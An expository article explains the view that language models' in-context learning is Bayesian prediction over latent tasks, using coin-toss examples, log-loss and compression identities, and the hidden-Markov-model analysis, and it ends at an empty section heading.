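# In-context learning as Bayesian inference over latent tasks

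## What in-context learning and Bayesian prediction are

In-context learning occurs when a language model performs a task better because its prompt contains examples of that task, with no change to the model's weights. Bayesian prediction is a way to forecast the next observation when the process that produces the observations is unknown. It averages the forecasts of all the candidate processes, with more weight on those that better fit the data so far. Several researchers have argued that in-context learning is a case of Bayesian prediction. On this view, the examples in the prompt serve as data about a hidden task, and the model's answer is an average over the tasks that are still plausible given those examples.

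### Predicting the next token

A language model takes in a text and returns a probability distribution over what comes next. The text enters as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of being the next one. To produce a paragraph, a program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it:

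$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

So a model that only ever predicts one token ahead still assigns a probability to every possible text.

A model learns to predict text during pretraining. Its developers start with arbitrary weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and run the network over a very large body of text. At each position, the training procedure compares the predicted distribution with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, most of them from web pages. After pretraining, the weights stay fixed unless someone trains the model further on a particular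 task. This further training is called fine-tuning, and according to the paper it typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples per task.

Nearly all of these networks are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for machine translation. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the text and revises it layer by layer. The operation that moves information between positions is attention. From its vector, each position $i$ computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, and it then receives a weighted average of the values at its own and earlier positions:

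$$\text{output}_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors. The better a query matches a key, the more weight that key's value gets in the average. A small network then processes each position separately, the next layer repeats these steps, and the last layer's vectors yield the next-token probabilities. Pretraining fixes how the network computes queries, keys and values, but the attention weights $a_{ij}$ depend on the text, so a network with frozen parameters can still respond quite differently to different prompts.

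### A prompt with examples in it

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, the paper that put the Bayesian account forward, illustrate the ability with a prompt of three lines:

> Albert Einstein was German
> Mahatma Gandhi was Indian
> Marie Curie was

The first two lines are demonstrations, each pairing an input with an output. The last line is the query, an input whose output is missing. GPT-3 gives its highest probability to "Polish". The prompt doesn't mention nationality, and many other continuations would make good English ("Marie Curie was a physicist", "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw").

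Brown and colleagues call a prompt few-shot if it has several demonstrations, typically 10 to 100, which was as many as fit into the 2,048 tokens GPT-3 could process at once. A one-shot prompt has a single demonstration, and a zero-shot prompt has only an instruction in words. In their tests on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3's accuracy was 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot.

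Brown and colleagues also tested GPT-3 on LAMBADA, a benchmark that asks for the last word of a passage. The passage alone doesn't indicate that the missing word must end the sentence, so a language model also assigns probability to words that would continue it. GPT-3's accuracy was 76.2% zero-shot, 72.5% with one fill-in-the-blank demonstration, and 86.4% with several. The zero-shot prompts had a different format, so not all of the difference is due to the number of demonstrations. Brown and colleagues suggest that the models needed several examples to recognize the pattern. If so, the demonstrations helped largely by making the task clear, since a few dozen filled blanks can teach little English vocabulary.

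### Why this was a puzzle

Xie and colleagues write that GPT-3 "was not explicitly pretrained to learn from examples". Training lowers the log loss on text, with no separate term for learning from examples. A model could presumably become good at predicting text by accumulating facts and grammar, without learning to pick up a task from two lines of text.

Few-shot prompts are also unusual documents. A biography usually goes from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation. In the prompt above, "German" is followed directly by "Mahatma Gandhi", a transition that ordinary prose almost never contains. So the model does well on text that is improbable under its training distribution, and any explanation of in-context learning has to account for this.

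Earlier machine-learning systems did badly when they had only a few examples. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recounts that some researchers took this as evidence that human learning must often rely on quickly building a model from prior knowledge, rather than on mere pattern recognition. This history made it even more surprising that a network trained to continue text did well with few examples.

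Brown and colleagues pointed out that a single stretch of web text sometimes repeats the same small task, so training on next-token prediction already gives a model some practice at picking up a task partway through a text. This helps explain in-context learning, but not what the network computes when it uses the demonstrations. Bayesian prediction is one candidate, and it can be defined using the example of a coin.

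### One coin and several priors

Somebody tosses a coin of unknown bias ten times and gets 7 heads and 3 tails. What is the probability that the next toss comes up heads?

Write $\theta$ for the bias, the coin's probability of landing heads. The *prior* $p(\theta)$ is a probability distribution over the possible biases before any toss. The *likelihood* $p(\text{data}\mid\theta)$ is the probability of the observed tosses if the bias were $\theta$; for a particular sequence of 7 heads and 3 tails it equals $\theta^7(1-\theta)^3$. The *posterior* is the distribution over biases once the tosses are in, and Bayes' rule obtains it by multiplying prior and likelihood and rescaling so that the total is one:

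$$p(\theta\mid\text{data})=\frac{p(\text{data}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{\int p(\text{data}\mid\theta')\,p(\theta')\,d\theta'}$$

Each bias makes its own forecast for the next toss, namely $\theta$. The *posterior predictive* averages those forecasts with the posterior as weights:

$$p(\text{heads}\mid\text{data})=\int\theta\;p(\theta\mid\text{data})\,d\theta$$

Take first a uniform prior, which treats all biases between 0 and 1 alike. The posterior predictive is then

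$$\frac{\int_0^1\theta^8(1-\theta)^3\,d\theta}{\int_0^1\theta^7(1-\theta)^3\,d\theta}=\frac{8}{12}\approx0.667$$

For any number of heads $h$ in $n$ tosses, the same integrals give $(h+1)/(n+2)$, which is Laplace's rule of succession. The answer is a little below the observed frequency of 0.7, which a forecaster would give by using only the single best-fitting bias. The average also includes the many other biases that fit the tosses nearly as well, and on balance these pull it towards one half.

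Now suppose the coin came from a factory that makes only two kinds, with biases 0.2 and 0.8, in equal numbers. The likelihoods are $0.8^7\times0.2^3$ and $0.2^7\times0.8^3$, and their ratio is $4^7/4^3=4^4=256$. The odds are therefore 256 to 1 in favour of 0.8, and the forecast is

$$\frac{256}{257}\times0.8+\frac{1}{257}\times0.2\approx0.798$$

Both calculations use the same tosses and the same rule, so the forecasts, 0.667 and 0.798, differ only because the priors do. The table below adds more data and a third prior, which is concentrated near a fair coin, as though we had already seen 50 heads and 50 tails.

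| Prior on the bias | No tosses | 1 head in 1 toss | 7 heads in 10 | 700 heads in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.700 |
| Either 0.2 or 0.8, equally likely | 0.500 | 0.680 | 0.798 | 0.800 |
| Concentrated near 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.505 | 0.518 | 0.682 |

All three rows are valid Bayesian predictions. If we can choose the prior after seeing the forecast, we can justify any forecast between 0 and 1. For example, a prior concentrated tightly enough around 0.31 will produce a forecast of 0.31 whatever the ten tosses were. Calling a predictor "Bayesian" therefore rules out very little unless we also specify the prior, which makes the claim falsifiable.

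To test such a claim, an experimenter needs data on which the rival priors make different predictions. In the table, all three priors give the same prediction before any tosses, and after a single head the uniform and factory priors differ by little more than 0.01. More data does not always make the predictions converge. After a thousand tosses, the prediction from the prior concentrated near 0.5 has moved most of the way to 0.7, but the prediction from the factory prior stays at 0.8. This is because the factory prior gave a bias of 0.7 zero probability, which no amount of evidence can raise.

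### The hypothesis in one formula

To get from coins to prompts, put a *latent task* in the place of the bias: the unobserved rule or source that generated a sequence. "Give the person's nationality" is one latent task, and "give the person's occupation" is another. The demonstrations take the place of the tosses, and the hypothesis, in the form that Xie and colleagues gave it (they write "concept" for task), is that a language model predicts according to

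$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\int p(\text{output}\mid\text{task},\text{prompt})\;p(\text{task}\mid\text{prompt})\;d(\text{task})$$

The second factor under the integral is the posterior over tasks, and the first is the forecast that each task makes for the query.

The nationality prompt can illustrate the two factors with some invented numbers. Suppose that a nationality follows "*name* was" one time in ten, and that each demonstration is 30 times as probable under the nationality task as under the alternative. The odds for the nationality task are then 1 to 9 with no demonstrations, 30 to 9 with one, and 900 to 9, or 100 to 1, with two. Suppose also that "Polish" has probability 0.5 after "Marie Curie was" if the task is nationality (she was a French citizen too) and 0.01 otherwise. The averaged probability of "Polish" then goes from about 0.06 with no demonstrations to 0.39 with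 one and 0.50 with two. More demonstrations of the same kind would barely change it, because the task is no longer in doubt. The remaining uncertainty is about Curie's nationality, and knowledge of that has to come from pretraining.

The formula is a mathematical identity that holds for any joint distribution over tasks and texts. The empirical claim is that a trained network's outputs come close to the right-hand side for a prior that one can specify without first looking at those outputs. The obvious candidate is the *pretraining task distribution*, from which the latent tasks behind the training text were drawn. This claim needs an explanation of why lowering the log loss on text would lead a network to this average rather than to a cruder rule. Also, since any training run covers a limited number of tasks, a network might predict as though no other tasks existed, much as the factory prior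 allows only two coins. Nobody can write down the task distribution for web text, so the cleanest tests use small networks and artificial data whose prior the experimenter chose.

The average may describe only the network's outputs, or it may also describe its internal workings. A pocket calculator can apply Laplace's rule by dividing the number of heads plus one by the number of tosses plus two. Its predictions match those of a Bayesian with a uniform prior on every sequence, yet it does not represent a distribution over biases. A transformer could likewise give the right averages without representing a posterior, or it could compute one through attention, and finding out which requires examining the network's internals. Other descriptions of in-context learning do not mention posteriors. The survey by Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023), *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, sets the Bayesian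 account beside work arguing that the forward pass of a transformer amounts to gradient descent on the demonstrations. These accounts may turn out to be rivals, or two descriptions of the same predictor.

Brown and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-3 learns tasks from scratch when prompted or recognizes tasks that it learned in training. They suspected that the answer varies by task, and that the model might learn to unscramble words from scratch but must have learned to translate during pretraining. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls the two abilities skill learning and skill recognition, and uses the Bayesian framework to explain only recognition. The coin example makes this division look less sharp, because the same rule can produce both abilities. With the factory prior, a predictor can only recognize one of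 two known coins, but with the uniform prior it can learn a bias that no earlier coin had. How much a Bayesian predictor can learn depends on how broad its prior is, so for a language model we need to know what prior, if any, it acquired in pretraining.

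## Why next-token training favours Bayesian prediction, and what the claim can mean

Suppose we train a small network on tosses of coins from the factory that makes coins of bias 0.2 and 0.8. Each training sequence consists of a hundred tosses of a newly picked coin, and the network sees only the tosses. In a large enough training set, many sequences open with the same ten results, say 7 heads and 3 tails in one particular order. About 0.798 of those sequences continue with heads, which matches the posterior predictive calculated earlier. The network's log loss on the next toss of these sequences is lowest when its forecast equals that share.

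The network therefore doesn't need to be given explicit information about biases or priors. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes such training samples as already filtered by Bayes' rule, because among samples that share an opening, the tasks occur in proportion to their posterior probabilities.

### The log-loss identity

The general result takes two lines. Write $h$ for the tokens so far, $p^*(x\mid h)$ for the posterior predictive under the pretraining task distribution, and $q(x\mid h)$ for the forecast of any other predictor. Given $h$, and with the latent task unknown, the next token has distribution $p^*$. Adding and subtracting $\log p^*$ inside the expected log loss of $q$ gives

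$$\mathbb E[-\log q(x\mid h)]=\mathbb E[-\log p^*(x\mid h)]+\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,q)\big],\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p^*(x\mid h)\log\frac{p^*(x\mid h)}{q(x\mid h)}$$

The KL divergence is the expected extra log loss from forecasting with $q$ when $p^*$ is the true distribution. It is never negative because the logarithm is concave, so $\sum_x p^*\log(q/p^*)$ is at most $\log\sum_x q=0$, with equality only if $q=p^*$. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) gives the identity in this form. Only the KL term depends on the network, so the posterior predictive is the unique minimizer of the expected training loss and is therefore called the Bayes-optimal predictor.

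On the factory's coins, after 7 heads in ten tosses, Laplace's rule gives 0.667 where the posterior predictive is 0.798. The cost is

$$0.798\,\log_2\frac{0.798}{0.667}+0.202\,\log_2\frac{0.202}{0.333}\approx0.061\text{ bits}$$

on the next toss. As the tosses accumulate, Laplace's rule closes in on the true bias and the cost shrinks. Feder and Urbanke trained one small transformer on coins of bias 0.2 or 0.8 and another on coins with uniformly distributed biases, then ran both on the first kind of coin. Over 256 predictions the transformer with the right training lost 2.293 bits less in total. For the two exact Bayesian predictors the difference was 2.290 bits, with a standard error of 0.015.

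Minimizing the loss determines the network's predictions only for histories that can occur in training. If the factory made only two-headed and two-tailed coins, no sequence would contain both a head and a tail, and the network could predict anything after such a history without affecting its loss. Errors on histories that occur very rarely have almost as little effect. Few-shot prompts are improbable as documents, so even a large error on them adds almost nothing to the loss on web text.

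### What the derivation takes for granted

Each training sequence needs a fresh draw of the latent task and fresh tokens. If developers instead train repeatedly on a thousand stored coin sequences, a network achieves the lowest possible loss by memorizing them. After a few dozen tosses, the history usually matches only one stored sequence, and the network puts nearly all its probability on that sequence's next toss. If the tokens are fresh but the tasks come from a short fixed list, the optimum is still Bayesian, with a prior that covers only the tasks on the list.

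The network must also be able to express the posterior predictive, and training must find the weights that do so. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) calls these conditions realizability and convergence. It proves that a network without memory of earlier tokens cannot in general match the Bayesian predictor, however flexible it is otherwise. On the factory's coins, the best such network predicts 0.5 every time and has a loss of 1 bit per toss, compared with 0.72 bits for a forecaster that has identified the coin.

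Depth can matter even though attention gives a transformer access to the whole history. In one of Feder and Urbanke's sources, each of 16 labels stands for a pair of coordinates that change independently of each other, and the table from labels to pairs is hidden and new for every sequence. After 1,024 tokens, the loss of two-layer transformers exceeded that of a predictor that knows the source exactly by 0.143 and 0.134 bits per token in two runs. The gap was 0.038 for the Bayes-optimal predictor and 0.040 for eight-layer models with more training. Feder and Urbanke changed size, amount of training and schedule together, so we can't tell how much of the two-layer models' shortfall was due to capacity and how much to training.

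If the test data come from a different distribution, the Bayesian predictor may no longer be the best one, and the network may stop following it, since training never tied the two together on such data. For example, on a coin of bias 0.7, a predictor with the factory prior keeps losing 0.041 bits per toss indefinitely, whereas the loss of Laplace's rule goes to zero. The first problem can occur without the second. Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on pairs of coordinates with a known table of labels, then scrambled the labels at test. In one setting, the transformer kept following the Bayesian predictor even though that predictor now performed badly. After 1,024 tokens, the Bayesian predictor was still losing 2.299 bits per token and the transformer was losing 2.309.

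In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) list much the same obstacles for large language models: limited expressivity, limited data, imperfect optimization and unfamiliar inputs. They still expect models to come closer to the Bayesian ideal as they improve. The identity implies this on average over training text, but not for few-shot prompts in particular, because a model can lower its average loss a good deal without getting better on them.

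### Four claims under one name

Someone who calls in-context learning Bayesian may mean any of the following.

1. The training optimum is Bayesian: the predictor with the lowest expected log loss is the posterior predictive.
2. The trained model's outputs match those of a Bayesian predictor with a stated prior.
3. The model's internal computation represents a posterior over latent tasks.
4. The model's predictions cohere as one probability model: a single prior over tasks could produce all of them, whatever the number and order of the examples.

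The claim about the optimum is a theorem, but it is weak for web text. The lowest log loss comes from predicting with the next-token probabilities of the process that produces the text. Calling those probabilities Bayesian requires splitting the process into latent tasks and a prior over them, which can be done in many ways. For example, all web text could be treated as a single task. The other claims concern actual networks, and each needs its own evidence.

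Even when the best predictor for the training data is Bayesian, a trained network may not match it. For example, a network without memory, trained on the factory's coins, predicts 0.5 for every flip because it can't use earlier flips. Its predictions are still coherent, because they match those of a forecaster who is certain that the coin is fair.

A network can compute the posterior correctly and still make the wrong predictions if it forecasts with only the most probable bias, or with 0.5 when the two biases are tied. After one head, its posterior is 0.8 to 0.2, and it gives another head a probability of 0.8, although the posterior predictive is 0.68. Its predictions also don't match any prior over biases, because every such prior makes heads-heads-tails and heads-tails-heads equally probable, while the network gives them probabilities of $0.5\times0.8\times0.2=0.08$ and $0.5\times0.2\times0.5=0.05$.

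It is harder to tell when a network gives the right outputs without a posterior inside. Feder and Urbanke write, "Agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation." Ortega and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which reads one toss at a time and carries a memory vector forward, on sequences of ten tosses. When they plotted its memory states in two dimensions, the states formed a lattice much like a table of head and tail counts. The counts are a *sufficient statistic*, a summary that keeps everything relevant to the posterior. Someone who knows the prior could work out the posterior from the counts, but the pocket calculator that applies Laplace's rule also stores them, without computing a posterior. For the factory's coins, the network needs only the number of heads minus the number of tails, because the odds on bias 0.8 are 4 raised to that power. Whether a network that stores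 this number "represents a posterior" depends on how strict the definition is.

If a network's outputs matched a Bayesian predictor's exactly on every possible sequence, they would be coherent. Experiments establish only approximate agreement on sequences of limited length, and as Ortega and colleagues note, accuracy on sequences longer than those in training depends on how well the network generalizes. A network could follow Laplace's rule for a hundred tosses and then drift away from it. A network can also be perfectly coherent but have the wrong prior, as it would if it applied Laplace's rule to the factory's coins. Coherence is therefore weak evidence that a model acquired the pretraining task distribution, though researchers can test for coherence without knowing the prior.

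### How far a network is from the optimum

Since no finite network will match the posterior predictive exactly, the claim about outputs is a matter of degree. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, analyse the distance for regression, where each demonstration pairs an input with a number. To build a prompt, they draw a task type (linear functions, say, or weighted sums of a few fixed curves), draw a function $f$ of that type, and generate up to $p$ noisy examples. They measure error by the squared difference between the model's prediction $M$ and the true value of $f$ at a new input. Under squared error the best possible prediction is the posterior mean, $M_{\text{Bayes}}$, and the risk splits in two:

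$$\mathbb E[(M-f)^2]=\underbrace{\mathbb E[(M-M_{\text{Bayes}})^2]}_{\text{Bayes gap}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E[\mathrm{Var}(f\mid\text{prompt})]}_{\text{posterior variance}}$$

The cross term vanishes because the average of $f$ given the prompt is $M_{\text{Bayes}}$. Like the log-loss identity, the split has an avoidable part and an unavoidable part. For example, Laplace's estimate of the factory coin's bias after 7 heads in ten tosses is 0.667, so the Bayes gap is $(0.798-0.667)^2\approx0.017$, while the posterior variance is about 0.0014. Better training could remove over nine tenths of the total error, but only more tosses could reduce the rest.

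Wakayama and Suzuki then bound the Bayes gap of a simplified transformer trained on $N$ prompts of $p$ examples each. Up to logarithmic factors, the expected gap is at most of the order of

$$m^{-2\alpha/d}+\frac{m}{pN}+\frac1N$$

Here $m$ is the number of features the network computes from each example, $d$ is the number of input dimensions plus one, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how smoothly the Bayes-optimal prediction varies with the prompt. More features allow a closer approximation but take more data to fit. With the best choice of $m$, the terms that involve it shrink as $(pN)^{-2\alpha/(d+2\alpha)}$. With three input dimensions and $\alpha=1$, the exponent is $-1/3$, so halving these terms takes eight times the data. With twenty input dimensions and the same $\alpha$, it takes about 2,900 times the data. This rate is an upper bound, so real networks may do better.

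The theorems are narrower than the title suggests. The bound applies to a network whose attention weights are all equal, so that it averages over the demonstrations. This suits examples whose order carries no information, but not ordinary prose. Wakayama and Suzuki also assume that functions and inputs are bounded and that training finds the weights with the lowest possible training loss, which sets aside the convergence problem. The split, however, holds for any architecture. In experiments with a GPT-2-style transformer, a fitted formula in both $p$ and $N$ explained 91% of the variation in the measured gaps, while formulas in only one of the two explained 3% or less. They treat this as support for the general trend, not for the exact exponents.

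For mixtures of task types, they show that the posterior variance is at most the *minimax risk* of the true type (the worst-case error of the best method for that type) plus a term that falls exponentially with the number of demonstrations. The first few demonstrations mostly identify the task type, and later ones help identify the function. The proof requires each new example to provide, on average, at least a fixed amount of evidence against every wrong type. This condition can fail when a flexible type contains a simpler one, because the flexible type's predictions approach the correct ones as examples accumulate.

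Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning*, work with log loss and ask how well an ideal learner could do. Their learner starts out ignorant even of the task distribution and applies exact Bayesian inference to $M$ documents of $T$ tokens each. Its average loss per token has three parts:

$$\underbrace{\frac{H(\text{documents}\mid\text{tasks})}{MT}}_{\text{irreducible}}+\underbrace{\frac{I(\text{documents};\psi)}{MT}}_{\text{learning what tasks share}}+\underbrace{\frac{I(\text{document};\theta\mid\psi)}{T}}_{\text{inferring this document's task}}$$

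$\psi$ stands for whatever is common to all documents, including the prior over tasks, and $\theta$ is the latent task of a single document. $H$ is entropy, the loss that remains even when the tasks are known, and $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits the text provides about the unknown. Every document helps to determine $\psi$, so the extra loss from not knowing it is spread over the whole corpus and becomes negligible. The extra loss from not knowing $\theta$ arises anew with each prompt, but with $K$ possible tasks it totals at most $\log_2K$ bits. For the factory's two coins the limit is 1 bit, however long the sequence. For a million tasks it is about 20 bits, or 0.2 bits per token over a prompt of 100 tokens.

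This gives a good reason why a few demonstrations can be enough. The prompt only has to identify a task, because the model has already learned everything else in pretraining. But Jeon and colleagues derive the result for exact Bayesian inference, so it describes what a transformer could achieve. The Bayes gap measures how close an actual transformer comes.

### Prediction as compression

The limit of $\log_2K$ bits is much older than transformers. A Bayesian mixture gives a sequence $x$ the probability $\sum_\theta p(\theta)\,p(x\mid\theta)$, which is at least as large as any one of its terms. For whichever task $\theta^*$ is the true one,

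$$-\log_2p(x)\;\le\;-\log_2p(x\mid\theta^*)-\log_2p(\theta^*)$$

Not knowing the task thus adds at most $-\log_2p(\theta^*)$ bits to the total loss on every sequence, not just on average. Information theorists use such mixtures in *universal prediction*, the search for a single predictor that does nearly as well as the best one in a class. Feder and Urbanke trace this work through Jorma Rissanen's papers of the 1970s and 1980s and a 1981 rule by Krichevsky and Trofimov, which gives heads a probability of $(h+\tfrac12)/(n+1)$ on the next toss after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses. Ray Solomonoff had gone further in 1964 by taking all computer programs as hypotheses and giving a program of $l$ bits the prior weight $2^{-l}$.

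Exact mixtures usually require too much computation. A year before GPT-3, Ortega and colleagues explained how training avoids this computation in *meta-learning*, where a system trains on many tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly. Their procedure resets the network's memory, draws a task, generates a sequence from it, adds up the log loss and adjusts the weights. The loss depends on the sequence but not on the task's identity, so the network has to average over tasks implicitly. Pretraining on web text follows roughly the same procedure, except that nobody designed its tasks.

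Information theorists cared about log loss because it measures code length. If a forecaster gives probability $p$ to the symbol that occurs, a suitable code can transmit that symbol in about $-\log_2p$ bits. The receiver runs the same forecaster, decodes each symbol and updates the forecaster before the next symbol arrives. The total message length is then the sum of the next-token losses, called the *prequential code length*.

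This length includes the extra bits needed because the forecaster has to learn the bias along the way. For ten tosses with 7 heads, the message would take 8.8 bits if both sides already knew that the bias was 0.7. With Laplace's rule, which starts with no knowledge of the bias, it takes 10.4. The additional 1.6 bits make the code slightly longer than the ten bits it takes to send the tosses as they are. A forecaster that learns faster needs fewer additional bits.

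Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024) argue in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* that, because next-token loss is a code length, training on it pushes a network to infer models from the prompt that are both simple and accurate, as Occam's razor recommends. The shortest description of a large dataset consists of a description of the process behind it plus the data encoded using that process, so a short total requires a simple model that also fits. The learning procedure also takes bits to describe, however, and could contain the dataset. They deal with this by minimizing the code length across many datasets. What counts as simple for the network then depends on those datasets. For example, if every coin in training had a bias of 0.31415, the network would need no bits to learn that number.

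Elmoznino and colleagues trained the same kind of transformer in two ways to isolate the effect of the loss. One version predicted the output for a new input, as usual, and the other predicted the output for an input already among the demonstrations. With many demonstrations, the two did equally well on new inputs. With few, the usual training did better, especially on harder tasks. In polynomial regression with 15 examples, the second version fitted high-degree curves to the noise. A Bayesian would expect this result, because the posterior predictive is optimal only when the target is unseen.

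They argue that compression explains more than the Bayesian view because it also covers networks that are not Bayes-optimal. But an account that fits both outcomes predicts less, and their own experiments show how much the loss does not determine. Given many examples from a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, a transformer trained on many such games did worse than an ordinary network trained from scratch on the one game being tested. They attribute this to underfitting and note that a transformer has only one forward pass to fit its examples.

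GPT-4 did far worse on Mastermind than the small transformer did, even with a description of the task in its prompt. It also did worse than a baseline that ignored the guesses and gave each answer a probability equal to its overall frequency in the prompt. GPT-4 may have had a prior that put very little weight on Mastermind, or it may have failed to update properly on the examples. We can't tell which from the score alone, because we don't know GPT-4's prior.

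## Latent concepts and the hidden Markov model analysis

To avoid working with an unknown prior, Xie and colleagues invented a kind of document whose prior they could write down. They then worked out how a perfect predictor of such documents would respond to a few-shot prompt. Coin tosses would have been too simple because their order carries no information, unlike the order of words in a biography.

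### Documents with a hidden concept

A *hidden Markov model* is a random source with an internal state that never appears in its output. At each step, it emits a token with probabilities that depend on its current state, and then moves to a next state with probabilities that also depend only on the current one. In a source of biographies, the states could be "name", "nationality" and "occupation", and the state "nationality" could emit "German" or "Indian". The probability of a text $o_1,\dots,o_T$ is a sum over all the paths that the hidden states $h_1,\dots,h_T$ could have taken:

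$$p(o_1,\dots,o_T\mid\theta)=\sum_{h_1,\dots,h_T}p(h_1\mid\theta)\,p(o_1\mid h_1)\prod_{t=2}^{T}p(h_t\mid h_{t-1},\theta)\,p(o_t\mid h_t)$$

Here the concept $\theta$ is the table of transition probabilities. Each document has one $\theta$, drawn from the prior $p(\theta)$ and fixed throughout. The early tokens therefore contain information about $\theta$, and a model trained on such documents can predict the later tokens better by inferring $\theta$ from the early ones.

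A prompt consists of $n$ demonstrations of $k$ tokens each, followed by a query. The first $k-1$ tokens of a demonstration are its input and the last is its output. All demonstrations share a concept $\theta^*$, and within each one the tokens follow $\theta^*$ as they would in a document. But each demonstration's starting hidden state is drawn from a separate distribution, which might always give "name", for example, and each demonstration ends with a delimiter such as a newline. The text within demonstrations is therefore good evidence about $\theta^*$, but the jumps between them, such as from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", could mislead a predictor trained only on documents.

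### From the posterior predictive to a likelihood ratio

Write $S_n$ for the demonstrations with their delimiters and $x$ for the query. In the posterior predictive for the output $y$, Bayes' rule turns the posterior over concepts into likelihood times prior, up to a constant that doesn't depend on $y$. Dividing by the likelihood of the prompt under $\theta^*$, which is another such constant, gives

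$$p(y\mid S_n,x)\;\propto\;\int p(y\mid S_n,x,\theta)\;e^{\,n\,r_n(\theta)}\;p(\theta)\,d\theta,\qquad r_n(\theta)=\frac1n\log\frac{p(S_n,x\mid\theta)}{p(S_n,x\mid\theta^*)}$$

$r_n(\theta)$ is the average log-likelihood ratio per demonstration between a rival concept $\theta$ and the correct concept $\theta^*$. For $\theta^*$, this ratio is zero, so the exponential factor is 1. If $r_n$ converges to a negative number for every rival, the rivals' factors shrink exponentially and only $\theta^*$ still contributes. For the factory's coins, when the true bias is 0.8, the ratio for the other coin converges to $0.8\log\frac14+0.2\log4\approx-0.83$.

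With coins this follows from the law of large numbers, because the tosses are independent once the bias is known. The demonstrations in a prompt are independent too, but the pretraining distribution treats them as consecutive sentences of one document, in which each affects the next. Most of the proof deals with this difficulty. The delimiter helps, because it shows that the hidden state is one of a few delimiter states, which limits how much the earlier demonstrations can affect the next one. Each boundary then adds at most a constant error, and Xie and colleagues obtain

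$$\lim_{n\to\infty}r_n(\theta)\;<\;-\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta)\;+\;\varepsilon_{\text{start}}+\varepsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

$\mathrm{KL}_j$ is the expected KL divergence between the true distribution of a demonstration's $j$-th token and the distribution that $\theta$ predicts for it. The sum is therefore the expected evidence against $\theta$ in one demonstration. The two error terms bound how much the fresh start of each demonstration and the delimiter could favour a rival concept.

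Xie and colleagues call $\theta^*$ *distinguishable* if the evidence exceeds the error terms for every rival concept. They first prove that if $\theta^*$ is distinguishable, then as $n$ grows, the predictor's top answer becomes the most probable output for the task in the prompt, so its error rate falls to the lowest possible. The theorem also requires the prompt's starting states to resemble those that normally follow a delimiter.

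Suppose there are two equally likely concepts, and each demonstration provides 0.5 nats of evidence against the wrong one (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit of information, about 1.44 bits). If the mismatch cancels at most 0.2 nats, the net evidence is at least 0.3 nats per demonstration. The odds on the right concept are then at least $e^{3}$, or about 20 to 1, after ten typical demonstrations, and at least about 400 to 1 after twenty. If each demonstration provided only 0.15 nats, the bound would no longer rule out the odds shifting toward the wrong concept with every demonstration. Longer demonstrations help because every token can add evidence, while the mismatch occurs only once per demonstration, however long it is. If doubling the length raised the evidence to 1 nat, the odds after ten demonstrations would be at least $e^{8}$, about 3,000 to 1.

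The error terms in the theorem are much larger than 0.2 nats in most cases. $\varepsilon_{\text{start}}$ is $\log(1/c)$, where $c$ is a lower bound on the probability of starting a document in any given hidden state. With 100 hidden states, $c$ is at most 1/100, so the term is at least 4.6 nats. Unless the delimiter favours the right concept, each demonstration has to provide more evidence than that for the theorem to apply. In-context learning may well work with less, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

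### Concepts that are hard to tell apart

A rival concept that fails the condition must predict the tokens of a demonstration nearly as well as $\theta^*$ does, since its total KL divergence over $k$ tokens is no more than the error terms. Mistaking it for $\theta^*$ should therefore do little harm, unless the difference between the two concepts is concentrated in the output token, which is the only token the task scores. For example, a nationality concept and a birthplace concept might agree about every word except the last.

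Xie and colleagues rule this out in two ways. In one theorem, they assume that the predictions at every position change smoothly with $\theta$, so a small total divergence implies a small divergence at the last token. In the other, they give the query a random length, so that predictions at every position are tested. In both, the excess error falls roughly as $1/k$. The second theorem does not account for the further mismatch between queries of varying length and demonstrations of fixed length.

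A test on GPT-3 varied the length of the demonstrations, using short passages from LAMBADA as queries. Five demonstrations of 200 to 300 characters gave an accuracy of 69.8%, and five of 500 to 600 characters gave 70.7%, even though the longer ones resembled the queries less. Showing the five short demonstrations twice gave 69.6%, while ten different short ones gave 71.4%. The theory predicts this ordering, but the support is weak because the differences are only a point or two.

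### The GINC experiments

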